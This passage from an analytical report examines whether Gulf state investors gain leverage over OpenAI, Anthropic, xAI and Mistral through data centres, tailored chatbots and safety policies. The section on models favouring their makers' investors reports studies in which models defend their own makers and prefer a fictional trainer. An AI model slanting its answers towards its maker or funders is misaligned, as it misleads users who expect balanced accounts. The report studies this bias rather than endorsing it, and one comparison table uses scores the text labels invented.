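*OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the other three. Abu Dhabi's government is using OpenAI's models to help officials check applications against its rules, starting with food imports. Mubadala will use AI to find and assess investments. Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, signed a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to the UAE's government, businesses and schools.

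There is no public evidence that the investment depended on these agreements, or that the agreements depended on the investment. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) mentions the deals and the funding talks together, but that shows only that they happened at the same time. The conference gave both sides an ordinary reason to announce their deals that day.

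Both of MGX's founders are included in the November agreements, Mubadala directly and G42 through a subsidiary. Someone in Abu Dhabi very likely discussed the investment and the contracts together.

Even so, the agreements look more like sales than concessions. OpenAI gained customers, and Abu Dhabi got services that OpenAI would gladly sell to almost any large buyer. If Abu Dhabi used its investment to get something OpenAI was reluctant to give, it more likely did so in the talks about more compute, whose terms are not public.

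The agreements may matter more in later bargaining. OpenAI can now lose Emirati contracts as well as investment if it falls out with Abu Dhabi, and it will have more to lose once Stargate UAE is running. Its relationship with the UAE is starting to resemble Anthropic's with Amazon, though on a much smaller scale.

### Humain's Saudi site for xAI

In Saudi Arabia, the data centre plan came before Humain's investment in xAI. The two companies announced a 500 MW site in November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. At about the same time, the Commerce Department authorised Humain to buy the same number of chips as G42. Humain invested its $3 billion in xAI the following February, according to Hancock.

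xAI might have agreed to the site because it expected the investment. A simpler explanation is that Humain wanted a stake in a company that was about to become its customer. Saudi money was not entirely new to xAI, since Prince Alwaleed's Kingdom Holding had invested in December 2024, but Kingdom Holding was not going to build the data centre.

It is unclear how far the xAI site has got. Humain plans more than 6 GW in Saudi Arabia and says the work is on schedule despite the war, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية. The projects with published details are much smaller. By September, Humain and the Saudi firm DataVolt had started building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).

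In October Humain announced another 84 MW of Nvidia-based computing, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). The customer could just as well be another company, but if it is xAI, its order covers a tenth of the planned site.

xAI needs the Saudi site less than it did in 2025. Its parent, SpaceX, already has 1.4 GW of compute, according to Heffernan (2026), in *SpaceX*. It plans to spend more than $74 billion on a 6 GW campus in Arizona and another campus in Texas, according to Sean (2026), in *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses*.

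### Mistral's campus outside Paris

MGX is also helping to pay for Campus AI, a €50 billion data centre project planned for Fouju, a village outside Paris, thousands of miles from the Gulf. It is funding the project with Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia, according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*.

The project was announced at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. That May the partners set a target of 1.4 GW and hoped to open the campus in 2028. As a close American ally, France does not need a chip deal with Washington like the UAE's. Local approval has been a bigger concern. In June 2026 planners were still explaining the campus to worried residents, and the regional environment authority had called its scale "extraordinary".

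MGX, a Gulf fund, agreed to invest in a site in France, where President Macron was offering reliable nuclear power and land. This counts against the view that Gulf funds invest mainly to bring compute home. France got the location it wanted, but it hardly needed to press a French lab to build there.

Mistral is adding computing capacity without waiting for the Fouju project. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for its own data centre (Laurent, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*, 2026). It raised another €3 billion in September, and Microsoft has agreed to use part of the capacity Mistral is building in Europe (La Clé Publique, *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne*, 2026). Mistral would have other ways to expand if MGX slowed the Fouju project to win concessions from it.

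### Anthropic's missing Gulf site

Anthropic is the most useful comparison for OpenAI, because MGX owns shares in both. QIA became a shareholder in Anthropic in September 2025, two months after Amodei's memo ruled out data centres in the Gulf. Anthropic's large compute deals since then have been with Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX, and none is known to include a training site in the Gulf.

The lack of a known site is only moderate evidence that Amodei's limit held. Cloud contracts don't always specify where the computers are, and Amazon has data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, so Claude may already run there for local customers. That would be a much smaller step than building a large training cluster, which Amodei opposed most strongly.

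MGX and QIA both invested in Anthropic again in May 2026, even though neither had visibly gained a data centre from it. This supports the claim that the funds are passive holders. But we don't know whether either fund ever asked for a data centre, and Anthropic had so many willing investors that it could easily have refused.

| Lab and site | First investment by the state partner | Site announced | US chip approval | Planned | Operating in late 2026 |
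|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Abu Dhabi | October 2024 (MGX) | May 2025 | November 2025 | 1 GW | Some chips in the UAE; amount unclear |
| xAI, Saudi Arabia | February 2026 (Humain) | November 2025 | November 2025 | 500 MW | None known |
| Mistral, France | Paid into the site itself (MGX) | February 2025 | Not needed | 1.4 GW | None known |
| Anthropic, the Gulf | September 2025 (QIA) | None known | None known | None known | None known |

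If state funding made labs dependent, the investment should come before the data centre. Only OpenAI's case follows that order, and one case is weak evidence, especially when labs have other good reasons to build in the Gulf.

### Other reasons to build in the Gulf

Power and permits are an obvious attraction of building in the Gulf. SpaceX's Arizona and Texas campuses both face public votes on 9 December. The company is presenting them as good for local communities amid a backlash against data centres, according to The Hill, quoted in Slashdot's *SpaceX To Invest $74 Billion Into Data Center Construction Projects* (2026). A Gulf monarchy can approve a site without a vote. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have both advertised their land and plentiful energy to AI companies.

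Energy is less plentiful than advertised. At full capacity, the UAE campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country uses now, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) argues that Saudi Arabia is having trouble connecting data centres to its grid on time. Since March, developers in the region have also had to consider the risk of missile strikes, unlike developers in Arizona. Cheap power and quick approval therefore explain OpenAI's decision in 2025 better than they explain its talks about more UAE compute in October 2026.

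OpenAI may also want to be near its customers. Abu Dhabi's government pilot runs on chips inside the UAE, and governments often prefer to keep their data in their own country. But a gigawatt is far more than a country of about 11 million people is likely to need soon. OpenAI's finance chief put the company's worldwide compute at about 1.9 GW in 2025. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. G42's chief executive also wants to sell AI services abroad, which would help explain the size.

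American policy fits the dates best. The UAE campus was unveiled during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, and the Saudi site during the crown prince's visit to Washington. The UAE had promised to invest in American data centres as part of its deal for chips. Washington had asked for the investment and the UAE wanted the data centre, so Emirati investment in American AI could increase alongside data centres in Abu Dhabi without any lab giving in to a fund.

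Some people in Washington see this as an advantage. Hancock reports that Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a think tank there, described the Gulf's eagerness to build as "an external accelerator" for the United States.

Gulf governments would want data centres even if they owned no shares in any lab. The UAE aims for AI to contribute 40% of its economy by 2031, and Saudi Arabia aims for 12% by the end of the decade. The Saudi firm DataVolt hopes to export computing power from NEOM, the region Saudi Arabia is building on the Red Sea (Martin, 2026, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*).

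In November a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $373 million for grid connections that could serve 1 GW of computing. The accompanying loan for chips covers only about 25 MW. A government that builds so far ahead of demand needs tenants, because an empty data centre earns nothing. Owning shares in a lab is one way to attract a tenant, but the need for one gives the lab some bargaining power.

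Singapore's state investors also back AI labs. GIC has invested heavily in Anthropic, and Temasek owns shares in OpenAI, but neither lab has announced a gigawatt campus in Singapore, which has little land or power to spare. State investment seems to come with large data centres where the state wants to host them and has the land and power to do so.

### A bargain or a concession

Stargate UAE would show leverage only if OpenAI had agreed to something it did not want, which seems unlikely. In March 2026 OpenAI called lasting access to compute "the strategic advantage" in its industry. The Abu Dhabi cluster will cost about $30 billion, and G42 is leading the work. OpenAI would probably have welcomed a similar offer from a partner that owned none of its shares.

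The talks in October 2026 are harder to judge. By then Iran had hit data centres in the UAE, and OpenAI was struggling to fill a funding round in which the UAE group was probably pivotal. A lab free to choose would have had good reason to build its next gigawatt of data centres elsewhere. But OpenAI was also short of compute, and the UAE may have offered a low price to make up for the risk.

The contract would help to show whether OpenAI made the deal to get the investment. If OpenAI agreed to pay more than it would elsewhere, or to rent capacity it did not expect to use, it was probably giving something up to get the investment. If it got a discount, the deal was more likely an ordinary one. A discount could still come with a political condition, but nobody has reported such a condition.

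### Shares of money and shares of compute

The available figures are rough, but they don't show labs putting a much larger share of their compute in a funder's country than the share of their money that came from the fund. A lab might do this if state funds had a lot of leverage over location.

Stargate's original target for the United States was 10 GW. The Abu Dhabi cluster would add 1 GW, giving the UAE about 9% of the 11 GW total. MGX could have supplied at most 7% of OpenAI's March round. The similarity between these percentages is weak evidence that data centres followed the money, because the first covers buildings planned over several years and the second covers a single funding round.

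The UAE's share will also shrink if OpenAI's American sites keep growing. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that one of them will have as much computing power as 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2028.

The planned Saudi site would be about 5% of xAI's capacity if SpaceX reaches the 10 GW that Heffernan says it is aiming for by the end of 2027. Humain supplied 15% of the round it joined. MGX has provided perhaps 5% of Anthropic's money, and Anthropic has no known capacity in the Gulf. The same comparison isn't possible for Mistral because MGX's contribution to Fouju is not public.

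All of these percentages depend on plans. Labs that have taken Gulf money currently run very little of their compute in the Gulf.

### After the site is running

Once a lab is using a data centre in a country, the government there has other ways to put pressure on the lab. The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar problem for mining and oil companies in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A government has to offer a company good terms to attract a mine, but once the mine is built, the company can't move it, so the government can demand more. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain.

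OpenAI is better protected than Vernon's mining companies, because the UAE is supplying much of what cannot be moved. If the UAE shut OpenAI out, it would need another tenant for an expensive building and would probably end up in a dispute with the US government, which decides whether it gets more chips. OpenAI could move much of its work to other data centres. Early on, it would lose 200 MW, equal to about a tenth of the compute it had in 2025. Losing the full gigawatt later would hurt more, particularly if OpenAI had promised that capacity to customers.

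A government would rarely need to go that far. If the campus uses a quarter as much electricity as the whole country does now, officials will have to decide who goes without when power is short. Cutting the supply to a data centre during a heatwave would look like ordinary grid management. It would be just as hard to prove that delays to building permits or engineers' visas were political. Nexithon Technologies similarly argues that in Saudi Arabia, whoever controls the grid connection can set terms for everyone who depends on it.

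The war has added another kind of dependence. A data centre near a military base that Iran has attacked needs air defences, which a company can't easily provide for itself. OpenAI would have to rely on the UAE and its allies, who would decide how well to protect the site.

This power would also outlast the leverage that comes from funding. If OpenAI goes public in 2027, it may no longer need MGX's money. But it will still need space and electricity in Abu Dhabi, and Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs MGX, also controls the company building the campus there.

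## Whether models, safety policies or public positions have changed

It is much harder to find out whether an investor changed a chatbot's answers, a lab's safety rules or what its executives say in public than to check whether a data centre exists. The closest thing to a documented case again involves Abu Dhabi and G42, which is leading the work on OpenAI's campus there.

### A ChatGPT for Emirati officials

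In February 2026 OpenAI and G42 were building a version of ChatGPT for the UAE, according to Albergotti's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (2026). OpenAI officials said it was for the country's government. The plan was to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further, so that it would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect. People familiar with the project said the new version would also accommodate the UAE's political outlook and its limits on speech.

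The evidence for political content is weak. The two companies were still working out the details, and Albergotti wrote only that the chatbot "may" come with content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI agreed. It is also unclear whether OpenAI has delivered this version, or whether the five-year agreement that G42's subsidiary signed in November covers it.

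The timing fits the claim that dependence on state funding gives governments leverage. Altman had asked Abu Dhabi's funds for money in January, and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and MGX. But a government buying software for its officials would ask for changes even if it owned no shares in the supplier. OpenAI was also adapting ChatGPT for students in Estonia, which has no known stake in the company. That version follows local school curricula, though, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would adopt the politics of a government that wasn't an investor.

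Everyone else in the UAE still gets the global version of ChatGPT, except for content that Emirati law prohibits. Facebook, Google and Apple have long removed content to operate in some countries, even though they didn't need those countries' money.

OpenAI published its rules for adapting models to countries, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), on the same day as Albergotti's report. They rely on the company's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that describes how its models should behave. Some of the rules are "red lines" that apply to every version, including those built for governments. OpenAI will not allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance, or to be used for large-scale manipulation.

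OpenAI makes stricter promises about the products it offers directly to consumers. Adapting ChatGPT to a country may change its language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces OpenAI to leave something out, the company must tell the user in each answer what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages, which are standing instructions that a company gives a model, to make ChatGPT less objective.

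A chatbot for Emirati officials might fall outside these stricter promises, because it isn't obviously a consumer product. The red line on manipulation could cover a government chatbot that fed the monarchy's views to the public, but it would be harder to apply to one that drafted briefings for civil servants.

The consumer rules also allow some censorship. If a law bans criticism of a ruler, ChatGPT could omit the criticism, tell the user it had done so, and comply with both the law and OpenAI's rules. Disclosing the omission is still much better than changing the answer silently, because the user knows to look elsewhere.

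Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, since people can trick a chatbot into ignoring its restrictions or run an open model on their own device. But Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, cite earlier research showing that censorship can work without stopping everyone, because making information harder to get deters many people.

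### How models answer questions about governments

No published audit appears to have tested whether Gulf investment changes what models say about Gulf governments. The most similar studies cover other countries or human rights in general.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's and Claude's answers to questions about 37 countries, asked in English and in each country's own language. The study used about 134 questions per country, and another model judged which answer was more favourable to the government. In countries with less press freedom, the local-language answer was more likely to be the favourable one. The study covered only languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country, which excludes every Arab state.

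Waight and colleagues studied China to look for the cause. In a large open collection of Chinese web pages, 1.64% of documents shared long passages with material the state had scripted or promoted. Among documents mentioning certain leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. They then further trained a small open model on articles scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 articles, it gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time.

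Commercial models showed the same tendency. When human raters compared GPT-3.5's answers about China, they judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50%, which is what chance would produce. The Chinese government is not known to own shares in OpenAI, so a government can evidently get more favourable answers from a lab's models without investing in the lab.

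Gulf state media could have a similar effect. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measures state media in a web collection that developers use to train models. State media supplied 5.3% of the collection's Arabic pages, and 83% of those came from outlets under state control. In English, Singapore's state media had 4.6 million pages, Qatar's 3.6 million and the UAE's 2.0 million, ranking sixth, eighth and twelfth in the world. So three of the four states whose funds keep investing in labs are also among the largest publishers of state media in English. All state media together made up only about 0.2% of English pages in 2025, but their share of pages about Emirati politics is probably much higher.

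Chatbots also look things up before answering. When Li and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media and asked about its territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, found that AI systems favour a country's state-controlled outlets in their citations when asked questions in that country's language.

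Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) tested models on human rights more directly in *UDHRBench*. They put 1,124 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to four chatbots, including Qatar's national model, Fanar. Experts then judged whether each answer upheld the right in question. The table leaves out answers that only partly upheld it.

| Model | State investors in its maker | Upheld the right | Undermined it | No usable answer |
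|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | MGX, Temasek | 73.1% | 11.2% | 0.1% |
| Grok (xAI) | MGX, QIA, Humain | 45.4% | 42.1% | 0% |
| Gemini (Google) | Google doesn't raise funding rounds | 48.8% | 35.8% | 0% |
| Fanar | A Qatari state project | 50.3% | 10.2% | 12.5% |

State investment doesn't predict these results. MGX owns shares in the makers of both the best and the worst of the three American models, and Gemini, whose maker didn't need a state fund, did almost as badly as Grok. But the questions weren't about Gulf governments, and some labels are debatable. For example, an answer counted against a model if it supported heavier policing of areas with more crime. The study also came mainly from the Qatari university that develops Fanar.

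*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, a 2025 audit, recorded which facts models omitted about human rights and crime when describing political figures in languages including Arabic. Its method would be better suited to studying how models describe Gulf rulers.

### Whether a model could favour its maker's investors

Some models discuss the companies that made them more favorably than they discuss other companies. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They published their method in advance so they couldn't adjust it to get a particular result. They scored each company's models from -1 to 1, where 1 would mean the models always defended their own maker and always condemned the others.

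xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear bias. *Value Leakage* (2026) used a different question, asking models how likely the AI bubble was to burst when the user was thinking of investing in a particular company. Anthropic's models favoured Anthropic, but two recent OpenAI models did not favour OpenAI. A bias this small can evidently appear or disappear with the question.

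Finke and Casper could not tell whether companies had trained this bias in deliberately, caused it by accident or not caused it at all. A model might therefore favour a funder without anybody at the lab wanting it to. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models that were told they were a fictional system called Kingo preferred the fictional company that had supposedly trained it. To favour a shareholder, a model would also have to know that the fund owned shares and treat it as an ally.

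### Four explanations for a softer answer

If Claude described the UAE's prisons more gently in 2026 than in 2024, it could be because an investor asked for the change, because someone at Anthropic guessed what the investor wanted, or because the newer model was trained on more Emirati state media. State-controlled outlets' share of all state media in English web pages rose from about 60% in 2024 to 93% in mid-2025, mostly because independent broadcasters had started to block the programs that collect training data. This shift happened at nearly the same time as MGX's first investment in OpenAI, in October 2024.

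Local law can also change a model's output. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* examines models whose makers must follow Chinese regulations restricting sensitive political content. The UAE could set similar conditions for any chatbot operating there, whoever owns shares in its developer.

Customers may want different answers too. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), Arabic-speaking raters marked down general-purpose models for giving "both sides" of matters the raters considered settled. A lab that trained its models on such ratings would move their answers closer to local opinion for purely commercial reasons. The same might happen with politics, although people who like a chatbot that respects family traditions don't necessarily want it to defend a government.

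Comparing labs from different countries doesn't separate these causes. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a model's home region affects its training data, languages and moderation rules all at once. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked the same models the same questions about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages and found that their assessments varied with the language.

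Liu and colleagues partly solved this problem by keeping the model and the request fixed and changing only the country. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a request about political activity in China than an otherwise identical one about a foreign or fictional place. This shows that the country affects the answer, but it can't show why.

### A test that could tell them apart

A better test would be to ask models released before and after the investment the same questions about a state that funds labs and a similar state that doesn't. Researchers would then put those questions to models from a lab that the funding state had not invested in. The scores in the table are invented and run from 0 (very critical) to 100 (very favourable). Jordan is the comparison because it is also an Arab monarchy and is not known to own shares in a lab.

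| Lab | Questions about | Before the investment | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded by the UAE | UAE | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Funded by the UAE | Jordan | 48 | 51 | +3 |
| Not funded by the UAE | UAE | 49 | 53 | +4 |
| Not funded by the UAE | Jordan | 47 | 50 | +3 |

The funded lab's answers became 8 points more favorable to the UAE, but also 3 points more favorable to Jordan, perhaps because its newer models describe every government more favorably. Subtracting the change for Jordan leaves 5 points. The same subtraction for the other lab leaves 1 point, which could reflect more Emirati state media in all labs' training data. The estimated effect of the investment is therefore 5 minus 1, or 4 points.

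Even those 4 points might come from something else between the lab and the UAE at the same time, such as a government contract. OpenAI would be a poor subject because it has Emirati investors, customers and a data centre. Anthropic would be better, since it has no known Gulf site of its own. Asking in English from outside the UAE would also reduce the effect of Emirati law.

Qatar's QIA invested in Anthropic in September 2025, and the UAE's MGX co-led the February 2026 round. EnterpriseAM's *MGX backs Anthropic, adding to a rich portfolio* described QIA as the only Middle Eastern investor known before that round. The different dates help test whether funding makes a model's answers more favorable to an investor's country. If it does, Claude should have become more favorable to Qatar first and the UAE later. However, the gap is only five months, and a lab might not release enough models in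 that time to show a difference.

The older models needed for the test were still available in 2026. Finke and Casper's experiment included Claude Sonnet 4, which came out before QIA invested, and Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after MGX did. A lab for the comparison is harder to find because MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and is a partner of Mistral. It has also backed Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google's DeepMind, as Varghese reported. Meta may be the best remaining choice.

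Testing models in Arabic could hide any favouritism between countries such as the UAE and Jordan, because models distinguish less between Arab countries in Arabic than in English. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), models gave identical answers for 14 Arab countries on 66.5% of questions in Arabic, compared with 46.5% in English.

The test would also have to be large. Finke and Casper used 206 stories and 25 ways of asking about them to detect a bias of 0.04 towards OpenAI, and any bias towards a shareholder is probably smaller. Nobody appears to have run such a test for bias towards a lab's state investors.

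### Safety policies and their timing

Both OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their safety policies soon after MGX joined a funding round. In April 2025, weeks after its $40 billion round, OpenAI said it might relax some safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. In February 2026, the month of its $30 billion round, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. It now publishes safety goals and risk reports instead.

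Competition explains these changes better than state funding does. OpenAI's new rule was explicitly about competitors, and Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace. Google DeepMind had taken a similar position before either of them, in February 2025, when it said its own safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them. Unlike the other two labs, it didn't need state money, because Google pays for its AI from its profits.

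Anthropic changed its policy while it was also in its dispute with the Pentagon, so the date alone can't show which pressure mattered. The effect of government pressure is much clearer in June 2026, when Anthropic added a stricter classifier after the US export-control order.

MGX and QIA invested in Anthropic again in May. When Anthropic released Claude Fable in June, it kept significant restrictions on cybersecurity, biological weapons and AI development, according to the law firm Cravath (2026). A fund that wanted a quick return might prefer fewer safeguards.

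MGX has publicly supported safety work. Varghese reported that MGX said the $65 billion round would fund more compute for Claude and "continued investment in safety and interpretability research". Interpretability research studies how models produce their answers. The statement is weak evidence of what MGX wants, because MGX gave up nothing by making it and no investor would announce that it opposed safety. But the statement makes it slightly more awkward for MGX to ask Anthropic to cut such work.

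The experts who worry about Anthropic's investors are mostly concerned about shareholders in general. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, reports doubts that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can resist financial pressure now that the company is listed. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, noted that the trustees have no say over daily decisions. If Anthropic cuts corners to raise its share price, MGX will benefit, as will any pension fund that owns the stock.

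### Authoritarian AI in China and Abu Dhabi

In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI and accusing the Chinese Communist Party of using AI to censor speech and repress dissidents. In June The Intercept responded that the paper never mentioned Abu Dhabi, a part-owner of Anthropic, and considered this a double standard because Abu Dhabi is, in The Intercept's description, a repressive and authoritarian monarchy. The Intercept also considered Anthropic as ethically flexible as its competitors.

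Anthropic's fullest known answer to this charge is in Amodei's 2025 memo, written before the charge was made. He argued that taking a government's money was less dangerous than giving it powerful hardware. That is a reason to treat an investor differently from a rival that trains its own frontier models, as China does, but it doesn't explain why a paper about authoritarian AI should leave the investor out.

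Anthropic had said more about chips for the Gulf before it took the money. In April 2025 it supported an American rule that limited chip exports to most countries, including the UAE, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. It also wanted to reduce the number of chips that buyers there could get without a licence. The Trump administration scrapped the rule the following month, before Amodei wrote the memo, so Anthropic had less reason to keep discussing it, whatever its future investors thought.

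Amodei still raised the subject in an essay in January 2026, after QIA had invested and shortly before MGX co-led the next round. He listed undemocratic countries with large data centres among those that might misuse powerful AI, but he wrote about them in general terms and considered them less dangerous than China. If he had been determined not to offend Gulf investors, he would probably have left these countries out, but the passage might still reflect some caution.

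Anthropic has continued to talk about risk since taking Gulf money. A Financial Times analysis, carried in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), found that five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. MGX owns shares in both companies, so its investment can't explain the difference. However, the analysis gives no figure for the years before Anthropic took the money, and it doesn't measure statements about Gulf governments specifically.

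Private investors have objected to Anthropic's positions more openly than any state fund has. According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*, Joe Lonsdale, an American investor in the company, said in September 2026 that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI wanted could leave a few large firms in charge of AI policy. He also said he was still proud to back Anthropic. The next month, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, criticised a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted, partly because it would have overridden so much state law. Most large American companies would rather follow one national law than many state ones, so that part of the bill can be explained without a foreign investor's influence.

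### Why silence is hard to count

The May paper's omission of Abu Dhabi is weak evidence that Gulf money makes Anthropic avoid criticising it, because labs rarely mention most governments. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the money has this effect. The paper would certainly leave Abu Dhabi out if it did, but a paper about competition with China would leave Abu Dhabi out perhaps 95% of the time even if it didn't. On these invented numbers, the omission should raise our estimate from 30% to only about 31%.

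A lab's silence would be more informative in cases where it would normally speak. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports on people who misuse their models, including hackers and propagandists working for governments. If outside researchers caught a Gulf government misusing Claude, and Anthropic left the case out of its reports while naming China and Russia in similar cases, the omission would be much harder to explain innocently.
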